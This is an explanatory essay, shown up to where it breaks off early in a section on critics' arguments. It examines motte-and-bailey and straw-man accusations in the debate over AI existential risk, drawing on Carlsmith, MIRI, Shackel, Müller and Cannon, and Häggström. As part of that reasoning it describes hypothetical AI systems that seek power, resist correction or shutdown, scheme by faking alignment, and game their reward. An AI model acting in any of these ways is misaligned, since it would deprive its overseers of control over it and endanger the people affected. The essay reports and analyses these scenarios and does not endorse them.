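# Motte-and-bailey and moving-target accusations in disputes over AI risk arguments

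## The AI risk case and the fallacies each side names

The AI risk case is the argument that people may build artificial intelligence much more capable than humans, that such systems may pursue goals nobody intended, and that they may then kill humanity or permanently disempower it. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed it since the 2000s. Its proponents are those who defend any version of it. They range from academics who think the catastrophe is unlikely but worth studying to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which expects human extinction unless governments intervene. Critics of the argument object to at least one version, and some also worry about AI.

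Much of the dispute over AI risk is about how each side argues. Critics accuse proponents of motte-and-bailey (defending a modest claim when challenged and promoting a dramatic one the rest of the time) and of moving the goalposts (changing the argument when the evidence goes against it). Proponents accuse critics of attacking straw men, or of refuting premises the case doesn't need. People make these accusations freely, but to make one fairly, a reader has to know what the case is and how many versions of it are in circulation.

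### Five premises

A reasonably complete version runs like this:

1. People may build AI systems that far outperform humans at work that confers power, such as scientific research, engineering, strategy and persuasion.
2. Companies and governments will have strong reasons to build and use these systems, and the systems will make and carry out plans in pursuit of goals.
3. Developers may fail at alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and may not notice the failure before they put the system to use.
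4. A capable system with unintended goals will tend to seek power and resist correction, because both help with almost any goal.
5. Some such systems will win the resulting contest, and humanity will die out or permanently lose control of its future.

The list stays close to the argument that Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out in six premises with a deadline of 2070. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. Probabilities of that kind multiply:

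P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

The product of the probabilities shrinks quickly as premises are added. Someone who gave each of six premises a 60 percent chance would consider every one more likely than not, but the product would be just under 5 percent. Carlsmith's own total was about 5 percent in April 2021 and had risen above 10 percent by May 2022.

Newcomers tend to find premises 3 and 4 strange. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review for philosophers, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini illustrate premise 3 with two small failures. Designers who wanted a system to win a boat-racing video game rewarded it for points, and it steered in circles collecting points instead of winning. Another system learned to gather shields as protection from monsters and kept gathering them where there were no monsters. For premise 4, they imagine a system whose goal is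 to prove theorems. Money would help it buy computing power and hire research assistants. The argument does not assume that the system is conscious or has humanlike desires. Premise 5 does not depend only on AI systems being extremely intelligent. Copying software is cheap, so AI systems could become very numerous, and people might hand them power voluntarily, as a military might with its drones.

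Critics have contested most of this. Bales and colleagues report Drexler's view that developers can build advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense, which would remove half of premise 2. They also report Müller and Cannon's argument that a system with full general intelligence would reflect on its goals and seek ethical coherence, so it might drop a monstrous goal. Bales and colleagues reply that many intelligent people in history threatened large parts of humanity without ever examining themselves in this way.

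Other writers divide the argument into different premises, which affects what counts as an answer to it. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) use two: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must deny one or the other. They describe two ways for the first premise to fail, a scientific barrier and a ban on the research, and two ways for the second to fail, one of them successful alignment. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) condenses a 2021 essay by Alex Flint into four premises: highly capable AI is likely this century, rapid shifts in power have historically brought existential danger, uncoordinated deployment for profit adds to the risk, and prudence demands precaution.

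Flint's version has no premise about what AI systems want, so refuting the claim about power-seeking would not affect it. The same refutation would seriously damage Carlsmith's argument, because without that claim its conclusion no longer follows at the stated confidence. But Flint also concludes less, since the essay ends by calling for caution and does not forecast catastrophe.

### How confident, and what to do about it

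Two proponents can accept the same five premises and still disagree widely about the risk, because one reads "may" where the other reads "almost certainly will". It helps to sort versions of the case on two scales.

One scale is confidence. At the low end, a proponent claims only that nobody can rule out catastrophe. A stronger claim is that the possibility deserves attention. *Public Explainer on AI as an Existential Risk* presents its scenarios as "likely enough to take very seriously" given what humanity could lose, but not as probable. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 or 10 percent belongs here too. Others think catastrophe is more likely than not. The top of the scale is near-certainty. The plainest example is *The Problem*, an introduction MIRI put on its website in February 2025, in which MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond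 aggressively and soon. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* also falls near the top, arguing that humanity is "very likely" to destroy itself within five years of inventing AI that can do science and engineering at a human level.

These figures are hard to compare because they rest on different conditions. Carlsmith's is the chance of a catastrophe by 2070, allowing for whatever precautions people actually take. MIRI's applies if governments fail to act, and the five-year estimate applies if someone has already built the technology. A person could consistently accept all three if they thought the technology was distant or a strong political response was likely. The same person may also give different estimates. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, as saying that if he were advising governments, he would put the chance of AI wiping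 out humanity within 20 years at 10 percent. It also quotes him as saying in April 2024 that he actually thinks the risk is more than 50 percent.

The other scale is the strength of the recommendation. The mildest is more research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, for instance, turns Flint's precaution into duties for researchers, such as openness and deliberate attempts to break their own safety claims. A middle position is to build the means to slow down, whether or not anyone uses them yet. An episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking with MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, covers the usual proposals: control of computing power, tracking of chips, thresholds for training runs, inspections, and an agreement between the United States and China. The strongest is a global halt. MIRI wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds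 humans at nearly all mental tasks.

People's estimates of the risk do not determine which policy they favour. Someone who puts it at 10 percent may want a halt because the stakes are so high, while someone at 90 percent may think a halt hopeless and put everything into research. Some well-known statements specify neither a probability nor a policy. For example, many senior AI researchers signed a one-sentence declaration, quoted by MIRI, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". People who agree on very little else could sign it in good conscience. That is useful for a petition, but it also leaves a lot of room for the manoeuvre that critics complain of.

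### Shackel's castle

Nicholas Shackel, a philosopher at Cardiff University, named that manoeuvre in 2005 in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, an attack on postmodernism. Shackel describes a motte-and-bailey castle as a stone tower on a mound (the motte), surrounded by an area of land (the bailey), which is enclosed by a ditch. People want to live in the bailey, but the ditch keeps out only small attacks. The motte is dark and dank but very hard to take. When a serious force arrives, the defenders retreat to the motte, wait until the attackers lose patience, and then reoccupy the bailey.

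A motte-and-bailey doctrine is laid out like the castle it is named after. Its bailey is a set of claims "desirable to its proponent but only lightly defensible", and its motte is a set of claims the proponent can defend but does not much care about. The doctrine survives because its holders use the bailey when unchallenged and retreat to the motte when challenged.

Shackel distinguishes a motte-and-bailey doctrine from a smaller device he calls a Troll's Truism, a single ambiguous statement by which "an exciting falsehood may trade on a trivial truth". His example in a 2014 post is "morality is socially constructed". On one reading, it is radical relativism about right and wrong. On another, it means only that our beliefs about right and wrong have social origins, which hardly anyone disputes. A motte-and-bailey doctrine is instead a body of claims, some bold and some safe, each of which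 may be clear. One can build such a doctrine out of Troll's Truisms or by redefining a word. Shackel's example of redefinition is Michel Foucault, who defines truth as a system of procedures for producing statements. When Shackel substitutes that definition into Foucault's own sentences about truth and power, they no longer sound striking.

The term spread through blogs in 2014, and Shackel responded that September. He admired the new uses but objected to calling the motte-and-bailey a fallacy. A fallacy is a bad argument, he pointed out, and a motte-and-bailey doctrine is a set of propositions, so it can't be a fallacy, though it makes fallacies easy to commit. The crudest is "Motte, therefore Bailey", in which someone offers the evidence for the safe claim as evidence for the bold one. He later told a journalist that "many people with many different doctrines" defend their beliefs this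 way (Murawski 2020).

Shackel called the diagnosis "invariably fatal" to a doctrine in the original paper and again in 2014, which is too strong. How defensible a claim is depends partly on who is defending it. An expert may be able to defend a claim that an enthusiast has to abandon, so we learn little about the claim from the enthusiast's retreat. It is also normal for a field that is still working things out to have a secure core surrounded by conjecture. Switching back and forth between the two would be damning, but it has to be observed in how people argue, because the written doctrine will look much the same whether or not they do it.

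In *Commentary on Shackel*, Harris (2003), a professor of rhetoric, had already made a different complaint about an earlier conference version of the motte-and-bailey idea. Harris thought the label lets an accuser attack from a distance without engaging with the other person to find out what they mean.

### Weak men, straw men and moved goalposts

The blogger Scott Alexander did the most to popularise the term "motte-and-bailey". *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (Alexander, 2014) includes an example close to the AI risk debate, about people who predict with certainty that there will be a "singularity". When challenged, they say the word just means a time when technology has become unimaginably different, which is hard to dispute. Everywhere else they use it to mean an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself in a runaway loop, a far less certain prospect.

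The post's more useful point, which Alexander credits to a friend, probably Robby Bensinger, is that motte-and-bailey is the mirror image of weak-manning. To weak-man a view is to answer a poor version that some people really do hold as if it were the best version available. Someone using a motte-and-bailey replaces their own claim with one that is easier to defend, while someone weak-manning replaces their opponent's claim with one that is easier to attack. Two people who know both terms can therefore get stuck, one complaining that the critic has picked the weakest proponent and the other that the proponent has retreated to the least controversial claim. Alexander advises dropping the label for the movement and naming the proposition under discussion. He adds that if it is still hard to tell who is cheating, the conversation probably went wrong several steps earlier.

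The weak man also has academic origins. In a textbook straw man, the critic attributes to an opponent a view the opponent does not hold, then refutes it. Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, added a second form, in which the critic does not distort the opponent's view. Ribeiro (2008), in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?*, summarises this form as selecting a relatively weak opponent and so misrepresenting the strength of the opposition in general. Aikin and Casey (2014), in *Don't Feed The Trolls*, describe a third form, the hollow man, in which the critic invents both a silly view and a vague group who hold it, usually with the words "some say".

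The range of confidence in AI risk estimates shows how these fallacies differ in practice. Reporting that Carlsmith thinks extinction is certain would be a straw man. Rebutting MIRI's 90 percent is fair, since MIRI published the figure and means it. The rebuttal becomes a weak man if the critic then claims to have refuted the AI risk case as a whole, because it doesn't address Carlsmith's 10 percent. Aikin and Casey hold that even a distorted or hand-picked opponent is harmless in some settings, such as a classroom. In their view, the fallacy lies in using one to close the discussion early and make the other side look incompetent.

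They also identify an opposite error, the iron man, in which someone improves another person's argument beyond what that person said. Their example is a 2012 television interview in which the American politician Eric Cantor denied that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. The interviewer correctly said that Reagan had. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that taxes had fallen on balance under Reagan. This was a different and better claim, and it made the interviewer appear to have missed the point. Proponents of the AI risk case can do this to critics even with good intentions. If one person writes that AI will kill everyone and a more careful colleague explains that this means the risk is worth taking seriously, anyone who objected to the original sentence now appears to have attacked a straw man.

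Moving the goalposts is a fault in how someone responds to evidence. Snopes, the fact-checking site, quotes a journalist who defines it as reworking the terms of a debate after it has started. In the clearest cases, one party sets a test, the other passes it, and the first then demands something further instead of conceding. For example, people who doubt that birds descend from dinosaurs have asked for a fossil with features of both, and when scientists point to *Archaeopteryx*, which has them, the doubters ask for more. The charge applies only if somebody actually set a test. A person who asks for an example, sees one, and realises that the request was badly worded has been vague, which is a smaller fault.

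In a motte-and-bailey, the speaker changes the claim and then changes it back, whereas moving the goalposts means changing what would count for or against the claim, usually in one direction only. People have long suspected the AI risk case of something like this. Carlsmith noted in 2021 that several writers thought its arguments had "drifted" over the years. He saw some truth in this but thought the basic thrust had stayed much the same. Separate tests are needed to tell whether a given change is a dodge or an honest revision.

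### What it takes to convict someone

A motte-and-bailey charge against a person needs four things:

1. The same speaker made both claims, in one text or in texts meant to be consistent with each other.
2. The claims are distinct, so that a reasonable person could accept the modest one and reject the bold one.
3. The speaker switched under challenge, offering the modest claim as the reply to an objection against the bold one.
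4. The speaker went back to the bold claim afterwards, with no new support for it.

Suppose a shopkeeper tells a residents' meeting that a planned cycle lane will close every shop on the street. When a neighbour asks whether that has happened on other streets, the shopkeeper says he only meant that the council ought to study the effect on trade. The neighbour has no objection to a study and drops the challenge. The next morning, the shopkeeper's leaflet repeats the claim that the lane will close every shop on the street, which proves the charge of motte-and-bailey against him.

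Without the leaflet, the accusation fails, because a shopkeeper who retreats to the modest claim and stays there has conceded. If he comes back with figures from three other streets, he is arguing properly. Accusers skip the fourth condition most often, probably because checking it takes patience. The philosopher Andrew Aberdein remarked to Murawski that searchable archives have made checking easier; when most informal argument was spoken, a switch left no record.

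Someone can meet all four conditions through muddled thinking rather than dishonesty, because none of them requires intent. A commenter on the essay *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* admitted to making the switch by accident, in private thought, "far more often than is comfortable".

### When the speaker is a crowd

A group can seem to switch between two claims when different members hold each one. Suppose a florist is also at the meeting. The shopkeeper says that the lane will close every shop, the florist says that the council should study the effect on trade, and each sincerely makes only that claim. To the neighbour, who thinks he is arguing with "the shops", the opposition seems to move from one claim to the other whenever he pushes. *Mob and Bailey*, a 2023 essay by the pseudonymous writer Screwtape, illustrates this by printing the same quarrel twice. In the first version,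 a man called Bob alternates between reasonable remarks and abuse. In the second, the lines are identical but a woman called Bella says the two abusive ones, so Bob is no longer inconsistent.

A motte-and-bailey can appear without anyone planning it. *Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation* gives the hypothetical example of twelve people in an online thread, some holding a bold claim, some a modest one, and some a close variant of one or the other. Anyone arguing with all twelve will see every symptom of a motte-and-bailey, though perhaps no one in the thread has committed the fallacy.

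Bales and colleagues find little consensus in the AI risk debate about the likelihood of catastrophe: a "small but vocal contingent" treats extinction as the default outcome, others think catastrophe is unlikely but worth taking seriously, and still others doubt even that. MIRI and Carlsmith disagree with each other, so a critic who reads one after the other could easily think that proponents back down when pressed, though neither has done so.

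People wrongly accused of motte-and-bailey have a hard time proving their innocence. *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* describes three groups: one always makes the sensible claim, another always makes the wild claim, and a third makes the wild claim and retreats to the sensible one. If someone in the first group produces links to show that their side has always been moderate, the accuser replies that moderation is exactly what a motte looks like and can point to the third group as proof, so no evidence that person offers would clear them.

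Shackel is less forgiving of the group. Because his target is a doctrine, he holds that people who declare allegiance to it can be open to criticism even when some of them make all the bold claims and others do all the defending. He has a point, since such a division of labour can be deliberate. The same essay mentions Finnish political parties, whose youth wings often make more radical claims than the parties themselves, partly by design, though nobody can prove it. But allegiance to a broad doctrine is weak evidence of collusion. Commenters on the essay suggest a better test, which is whether the moderate will say in public that the bold claim is wrong. A moderate who says so only in private, and benefits from the attention the bold claims attract, deserves some suspicion.

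Screwtape's remedy is to pick one person and ask what they believe. This also works for organisations that publish a common position. MIRI gives its figure as the view of its research leadership, so a critic can hold MIRI, but not Carlsmith, to that figure.

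## The critics' charge that proponents defend less than they advocate

Critics accuse proponents of advocating the claim that AI will probably destroy humanity while defending only the claim that it might. The accusation is easy to make about a movement, but it is hard to show that any particular person has done this. In the best-known examples, critics have found some real faults, including bad inferences and careless wording, but none of the examples meets all four conditions for a motte-and-bailey.

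### Possible doom and probable doom

In a chapter of George Eliot's *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), the narrator imagines machines that learn to repair and reproduce themselves until they "drive men altogether out of the field". Gross (2025) reprinted the chapter in *AI Doomerism in 1879* on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, presenting it as a surprisingly good anticipation of modern fears. In a comment, Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, an AI company, argued that if a Victorian novelist could foresee the core worry, it can't depend in any deep way on the details of deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that produced today's AI. Yet proponents often present their case as grounded in those details.

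A commenter who disagreed said that Leonardo da Vinci believed in flying machines without understanding aerodynamics, and that this does not discredit the Wright brothers. The commenter argued that the idea that something smarter than humans might displace them is simple and old, and that we use technical knowledge to decide how far to raise or lower its probability. Barnett replied that the simple idea supports only the claim that doom is possible, while many proponents say it is probable.

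Barnett made the motte-and-bailey accusation in the comments on *AI Doomerism in 1879*, after someone defended the simple thought that advanced AI could be dangerous as compelling in its own right. He replied that this claim needs little evidence, and that one could say the same of extraterrestrials or large-scale human cloning. The claim that doom is likely, he argued, needs much more evidence. He added that many people who make this stronger claim say technical arguments support them, such as the counting argument for scheming.

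A scheming AI pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can gain power later. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges describes the general pattern of a counting argument, which he associates with creationists. The arguer counts the possible states of something, shows that only a tiny fraction work, and concludes that nobody could hit on one at random. Applied to scheming, the argument is that far more goals would lead an AI to fake good behaviour than to behave well sincerely, so training will probably produce a faker. Barnett said that if the case for doom doesn't rely on such arguments, it is a mistake to debate them as if they were what divides the two sides. The strongest version of his complaint is that proponents cite technical arguments to justify their confidence, then disown them under questioning without becoming any less confident.

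Barnett also suggested a way to find out what someone's confidence is based on. Suppose abstract reasoning available in the 19th century justified a 5 percent estimate of catastrophe, and a person moved to 95 percent after seeing what deep learning could do. Most of that person's concern would come from deep learning, so new facts about it ought to be able to reduce the concern. A person who would already have said 95 percent in 1879 could not cite the technical arguments as the basis for that estimate.

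One reply was that the word "technical" is a distraction. When somebody warns of a flood, the reply went, we care less about how well they understand hydrodynamics than about how sure they are of the water's direction and the shape of the land. People are indeed justifiably confident about many things they couldn't explain to a physicist. But someone who has seen the river and knows the valley has evidence that a flood is probable, whereas the thought that smarter minds seem dangerous gives no such evidence about AI. The person who drew the comparison seems to have accepted this, and said that other arguments justified more confident concern.

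Another reply split the probability in two:

P(catastrophe from AI soon) = P(superhuman AI soon) × P(catastrophe given superhuman AI soon)

Recent test results can raise the first factor while the old abstract arguments supply the second. A proponent could then become much more worried because of deep learning without changing the original argument. Barnett objected that anyone who always expected such AI to arrive eventually should not grow more pessimistic just because time is passing. He is right about the risk over all future time, unless an early arrival leaves less time to prepare. But his objection doesn't apply to the risk over the next ten years, which depends on whether the technology arrives by then.

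Barnett's two claims are distinct, but he did not show one person retreating from the bold claim to the modest one and then going back. A commenter who asked him for names thought that abstract arguments could justify a risk estimate above 5 percent but not one above 50, and personally put the risk below 50, so that commenter did not hold the bold claim. The specific text Barnett did cite, the announcement of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes the bold claim without hedging, so it isn't a retreat either.

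Later that year, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that there was "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unified their critics. Their frustration is understandable, but the lack of a standard argument also makes it more likely that Barnett was seeing different people who disagreed with each other. Proponents should still answer the question behind his accusation by each saying what their confidence depends on and how far it would fall if that argument failed.

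### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Two philosophers made a more formal version of the charge. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct what they consider the standard argument:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

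The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the second premise the orthogonality thesis in 2012 because it treats intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles along which minds can vary freely. The usual illustration is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which uses its superhuman abilities to turn the whole Earth, including people, into paperclips.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only by reading "intelligence" differently in each. In the first, it has to mean general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities, because Bostrom's superintelligence outdoes people "in virtually all domains of interest". In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding the means to a given end. If the meaning changes between premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. They then try to repair the argument by using one meaning throughout.

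| Meaning of "intelligence" | AI will surpass us and escape control | It could have any goal |
|---|---|---|
| General | Plausible | Doubtful: the AI could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do |
| Instrumental | Doubtful: skill at a fixed task is not dangerous outside that task | Plausible |

The Go program AlphaGo, for instance, plays better than any human but is no threat to anyone, because it deals only with the board. To become dangerous, it would have to step outside the game and realise that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A dangerous Go program would have to think like the general. They think it is arbitrary for proponents to assume that such a program would realise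 that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but would never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Cannon summarised the paper on LessWrong, in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, and invited readers to find what the two had missed. The mathematician Olle Häggström gave the fullest reply in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), which argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He reasons that a goal such as winning at Go gives an AI reason to think about anything that affects its chances, including its off switch, so it doesn't need a second kind of intelligence to consider things outside the game.

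Häggström replies to the accusation of arbitrariness that the line falls between means and final ends. A superintelligent AI could consider replacing its final goal, but it would judge the alternatives by the goal it already holds. The paperclip maker would switch to, say, protecting ecosystems only if that led to more paperclips, which it usually wouldn't. It could understand the sentence "killing all humans is bad" and still judge it false, if "bad" means bad for paperclip production. He also points out that greater intelligence makes some beliefs harder to reach, such as the belief that the moon is made of green cheese.

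Häggström imagines a paperclip-making AI confronted by a more powerful AI, which threatens to destroy it unless it adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, but promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The paperclip maker would rewrite its own goal to secure those paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) therefore distinguishes two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The strong version holds that nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, and the weak version holds that nearly every pairing is possible in some environment.

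Häggström admits that his reply could fail if morality is objective. Objective morality would make an AI behave well only if there were moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent being could discover them, and discovering them compelled it to act on them. He doubts this combination, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order", but concedes that his own argument is somewhat circular because it assumes stable final goals. His reply also works best for an AI with one clear goal. He suggests that humans may have no final goals at all, and an AI as muddled as we are would lack such a firm standard.

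Müller and Cannon accuse proponents of equivocation, or changing the meaning of a word partway through an argument. Both premises are in view throughout, so proponents don't retreat from a claim and later return to it, as a motte-and-bailey requires. The equivocation charge isn't proved either, because Häggström offers a single meaning of the word on which both premises could be true. People still dispute the second premise. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values, on the grounds that intelligence evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so what they learn depends on what they need. But the way minds evolved might make the paperclip maker improbable without making it impossible.

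*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, makes a related complaint. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting and steering the world. The reviewer objects that this assumes the conclusion, because it makes any sufficiently intelligent system a world-shaping agent by definition. The ability to predict often exists without the ability to steer. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a commute but cannot clear the traffic.

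One review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accuses them of equivocating on "intelligence", which they define to include both prediction and steering. The difference between the two is a good reason to watch how they use the word, and the reviewer would be right if they had shown only that AI predicts better than people and concluded that it steers better too. But under their definition a system that only predicts isn't intelligent, and whether anyone will build one that does both is a further question. The definition also doesn't settle where such a system would steer, so they need a separate argument that its goals would differ from ours. As evidence that prediction and steering remain separate, the review describes language models as pure predictors and says that programmers build the planning parts of AI agents by traditional methods. This is out of date,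 since companies now train the models themselves to plan and carry out long tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't retreat to a modest claim when they write of their thesis, "We do not mean that as hyperbole."

### From "could" to "will"

Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, it describes only what is possible. A commenter on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, borrows an example from Ben Garfinkel: one could in principle give a car any goal at all, which tells us almost nothing about what cars will do. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good, and many of its members work on AI risk.)

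The essay accuses people in that movement of a motte-and-bailey with two baileys. The motte is that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any motivation, so nobody can assume it will be friendly. The inner bailey is that there is a substantial chance it will be unfriendly. The outer bailey is that AI is almost certain to have a bad motivation, because intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated and only a few possible motivations are compatible with human survival. The word "orthogonal" adds to the confusion, because many people take it to mean "uncorrelated".

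The evidence is mixed. In one of the writer's online polls, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implied little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are small and the results changed with the wording, so the polls show that some people are confused but not how many. The named examples don't prove the charge either. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, openly stated the bold claim and argued for it when he asked why we should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space without a specific reason to think we would.

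The writer's more telling evidence is an anecdote. When he told effective altruists that he doubted the level of risk, several responded with Bostrom's remark about the two axes. They answered a doubt about probability with a point about possibility, a bad argument that Shackel called "Motte, therefore Bailey". But the essay doesn't report whether they retreated when challenged or what they said later, so the anecdote doesn't show that they did anything worse than argue badly.

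A commenter on the essay thought he had found the same mistake in Yudkowsky, and quoted a four-point argument that began with orthogonality and ended with the claim that unfriendly AI is a critical problem. He said the argument showed only that AI is not necessarily safe, and left open whether making it safe would be easy. Someone else pointed out that Yudkowsky's next sentence began, "But there are further reasons why the above problem might be difficult to solve". The first commenter replied that he hadn't seen it.

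Häggström is careful to distinguish the claim he defends from the stronger one he believes. He acknowledges that his argument against Müller and Cannon establishes only that the probability of catastrophe is above zero. In a footnote, he adds that he doesn't want "nonzero" to be read as "very small", and that his own estimate for the next hundred years is around 10 percent. He gives his reasons for that number in a separate book. A reader can therefore reject the 10 percent and still know which claim the paper was meant to support. Müller and Cannon are similarly careful. They conclude that there is no sound argument yet, but warn that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage and say that existential risk is worth investigating in case they are wrong.

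Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". They use the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's phrase "radical foreshortening of the conditional" for the habit of speculating about what would happen if a technology existed and then treating the result as something to deal with now. For example, an author might write that if an AI became conscious it could resist us, and a few pages later discuss how to respond to its resistance.

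This supports the critics' view that possibility is often treated as probability. It is weaker evidence about proponents of the AI risk case as a group. Some of the papers define dangerous AI as sentient or self-aware, which the case does not require. Bareis and colleagues searched only two academic databases, in September 2024, so they left out the books and online essays where much of the argument takes place. They also assess what each paper assumes but do not track whether writers switch claims when challenged, which would be needed to establish a motte-and-bailey.

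### What the signatories of the 2023 statement meant

The usual example from public advocacy is the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI that researchers and executives signed in May 2023. It says that the whole world should give priority to reducing that risk, and it names nuclear war and pandemics as dangers that deserve the same treatment. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that organised the statement, went further in the headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War". A person can think two dangers both deserve priority without thinking them equally large, so the headline claimed more than the signatories had.

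The organisers were open about why they kept the statement short. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble explaining that people find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might "open up discussion". *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, described "numerous pathways" to large-scale harm, including people using AI to make biological weapons. Someone who feared only that people would use AI this way could sign the statement while rejecting the idea of an AI with unintended goals.

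The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement and regretted it within days. On 1 June, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had taken the statement to mean that AI belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and that governments could spend as much effort on it as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction". Schneier had signed a bold claim and retreated to a modest one when the headlines appeared, but he then kept to the modest claim and conceded his mistake, so the charge against him does not meet the fourth condition.

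In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue that if the signatories believed existing AI systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, the executives among them should have shut down their data centres and handed everything over to national governments, and the researchers should have called for the elimination of such systems. Since they didn't, Lazar and colleagues infer that most of them thought runaway AI was some way off and would require an unpredictable scientific advance. In that case, they argue, more urgent harms should come first.

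Schneier said that he agreed with this description, but he is one signatory, and the inference leaves out other positions that people could sincerely hold. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed and kept developing AI. An executive might think the danger is real but years away, or believe that rivals would carry on if one company stopped. Either reason would make their behaviour consistent, although both are very convenient for people in their position. Other signatories also gave mild advice. Hendrycks said it was not too early "to put guardrails in place and set up institutions" and called for a level of effort like that devoted to nuclear war, but he did not ask for data centres to close.

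The charge fits the centre best, because it published both the cautious sentence and the bolder headline, and the two make different claims. But there is no record of it defending the headline by pointing to the sentence and then going back to the headline. The more serious problem arose when others repeated the statement. As Bareis and colleagues note, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament that September. The Parliament heard an expert warning of extinction, although at least one of the experts who signed the statement had meant something much weaker. It would have learned more from a survey asking each signatory for a probability and a preferred policy.

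### Arguments that claim only a modest risk

Some proponents avoid the problem by making only the modest claim. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* argues that AI is likely to change every aspect of life faster and more dramatically than anything since the dawn of our species, and that such change is difficult to steer, especially when powerful countries, companies and AIs want different things. It concludes that the result might be extremely bad for human flourishing. It explicitly says that the argument implies nothing about how likely extinction is, and it treats debates over precise probabilities as a distraction.

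The recommendations are consistent with that. They include governments that can respond sensibly to surprises, a deeper understanding of the technology, peace, the rule of law, and the chance for AIs to make mutually beneficial trades with people. The writer also speculates that we might need many AIs wiser than ourselves to get through the period. A critic who accused the writer of secretly advocating a global halt, or the view that doom is nearly certain, would have no evidence, so the charge fails the first condition. Critics would do better to challenge the first premise, which is a strong claim.

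A modest claim about probability can still leave it unclear how bad the outcome would be. Existential risk includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. *Levels of Doom* describes how someone who is really worried about extinction might talk about existential risk instead, which is easier to defend because it also covers disempowerment. If a critic argues that a superintelligence would have no reason to kill everyone, that person can reply that disempowerment would be bad enough. That may be true, and the essay points out that many of Yudkowsky's arguments would still hold if the concern were disempowerment, but the critic has still answered the claim about extinction. The essay also describes people on the other side who do the same thing, welcoming superintelligence for its own sake but defending it in public as a source of abundance and stability.

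## The proponents' charge that critics attack arguments nobody made

Proponents say that critics have spent years refuting claims no careful proponent believed. On this account, critics wrote about machines that would become conscious, turn evil and arrive any day, when the actual case concerned capable machines with the wrong goals, arriving at an unknown date. The exchanges of 2014 to 2020 are a good test of the charge because many of them concern one book, *Superintelligence* (2014), by Nick Bostrom, who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The book sets out the AI risk case at length, so we can compare what critics attacked with what he wrote. Some critics did attack a straw man, others found real weaknesses, and several did both in the same essay.

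### Machines that hate us

In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), the roboticist Rodney Brooks told readers to relax about "malevolent AI". He thought people who feared it had confused recent progress in machine learning with the much harder job of building a being with a will of its own. *Human-level AI always 25 years away* (Wei, 2014) quotes his view that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". The philosopher John Searle similarly argued, in a review of Bostrom's book, that computers aren't conscious, so they have no real motives and can't set out to destroy us.

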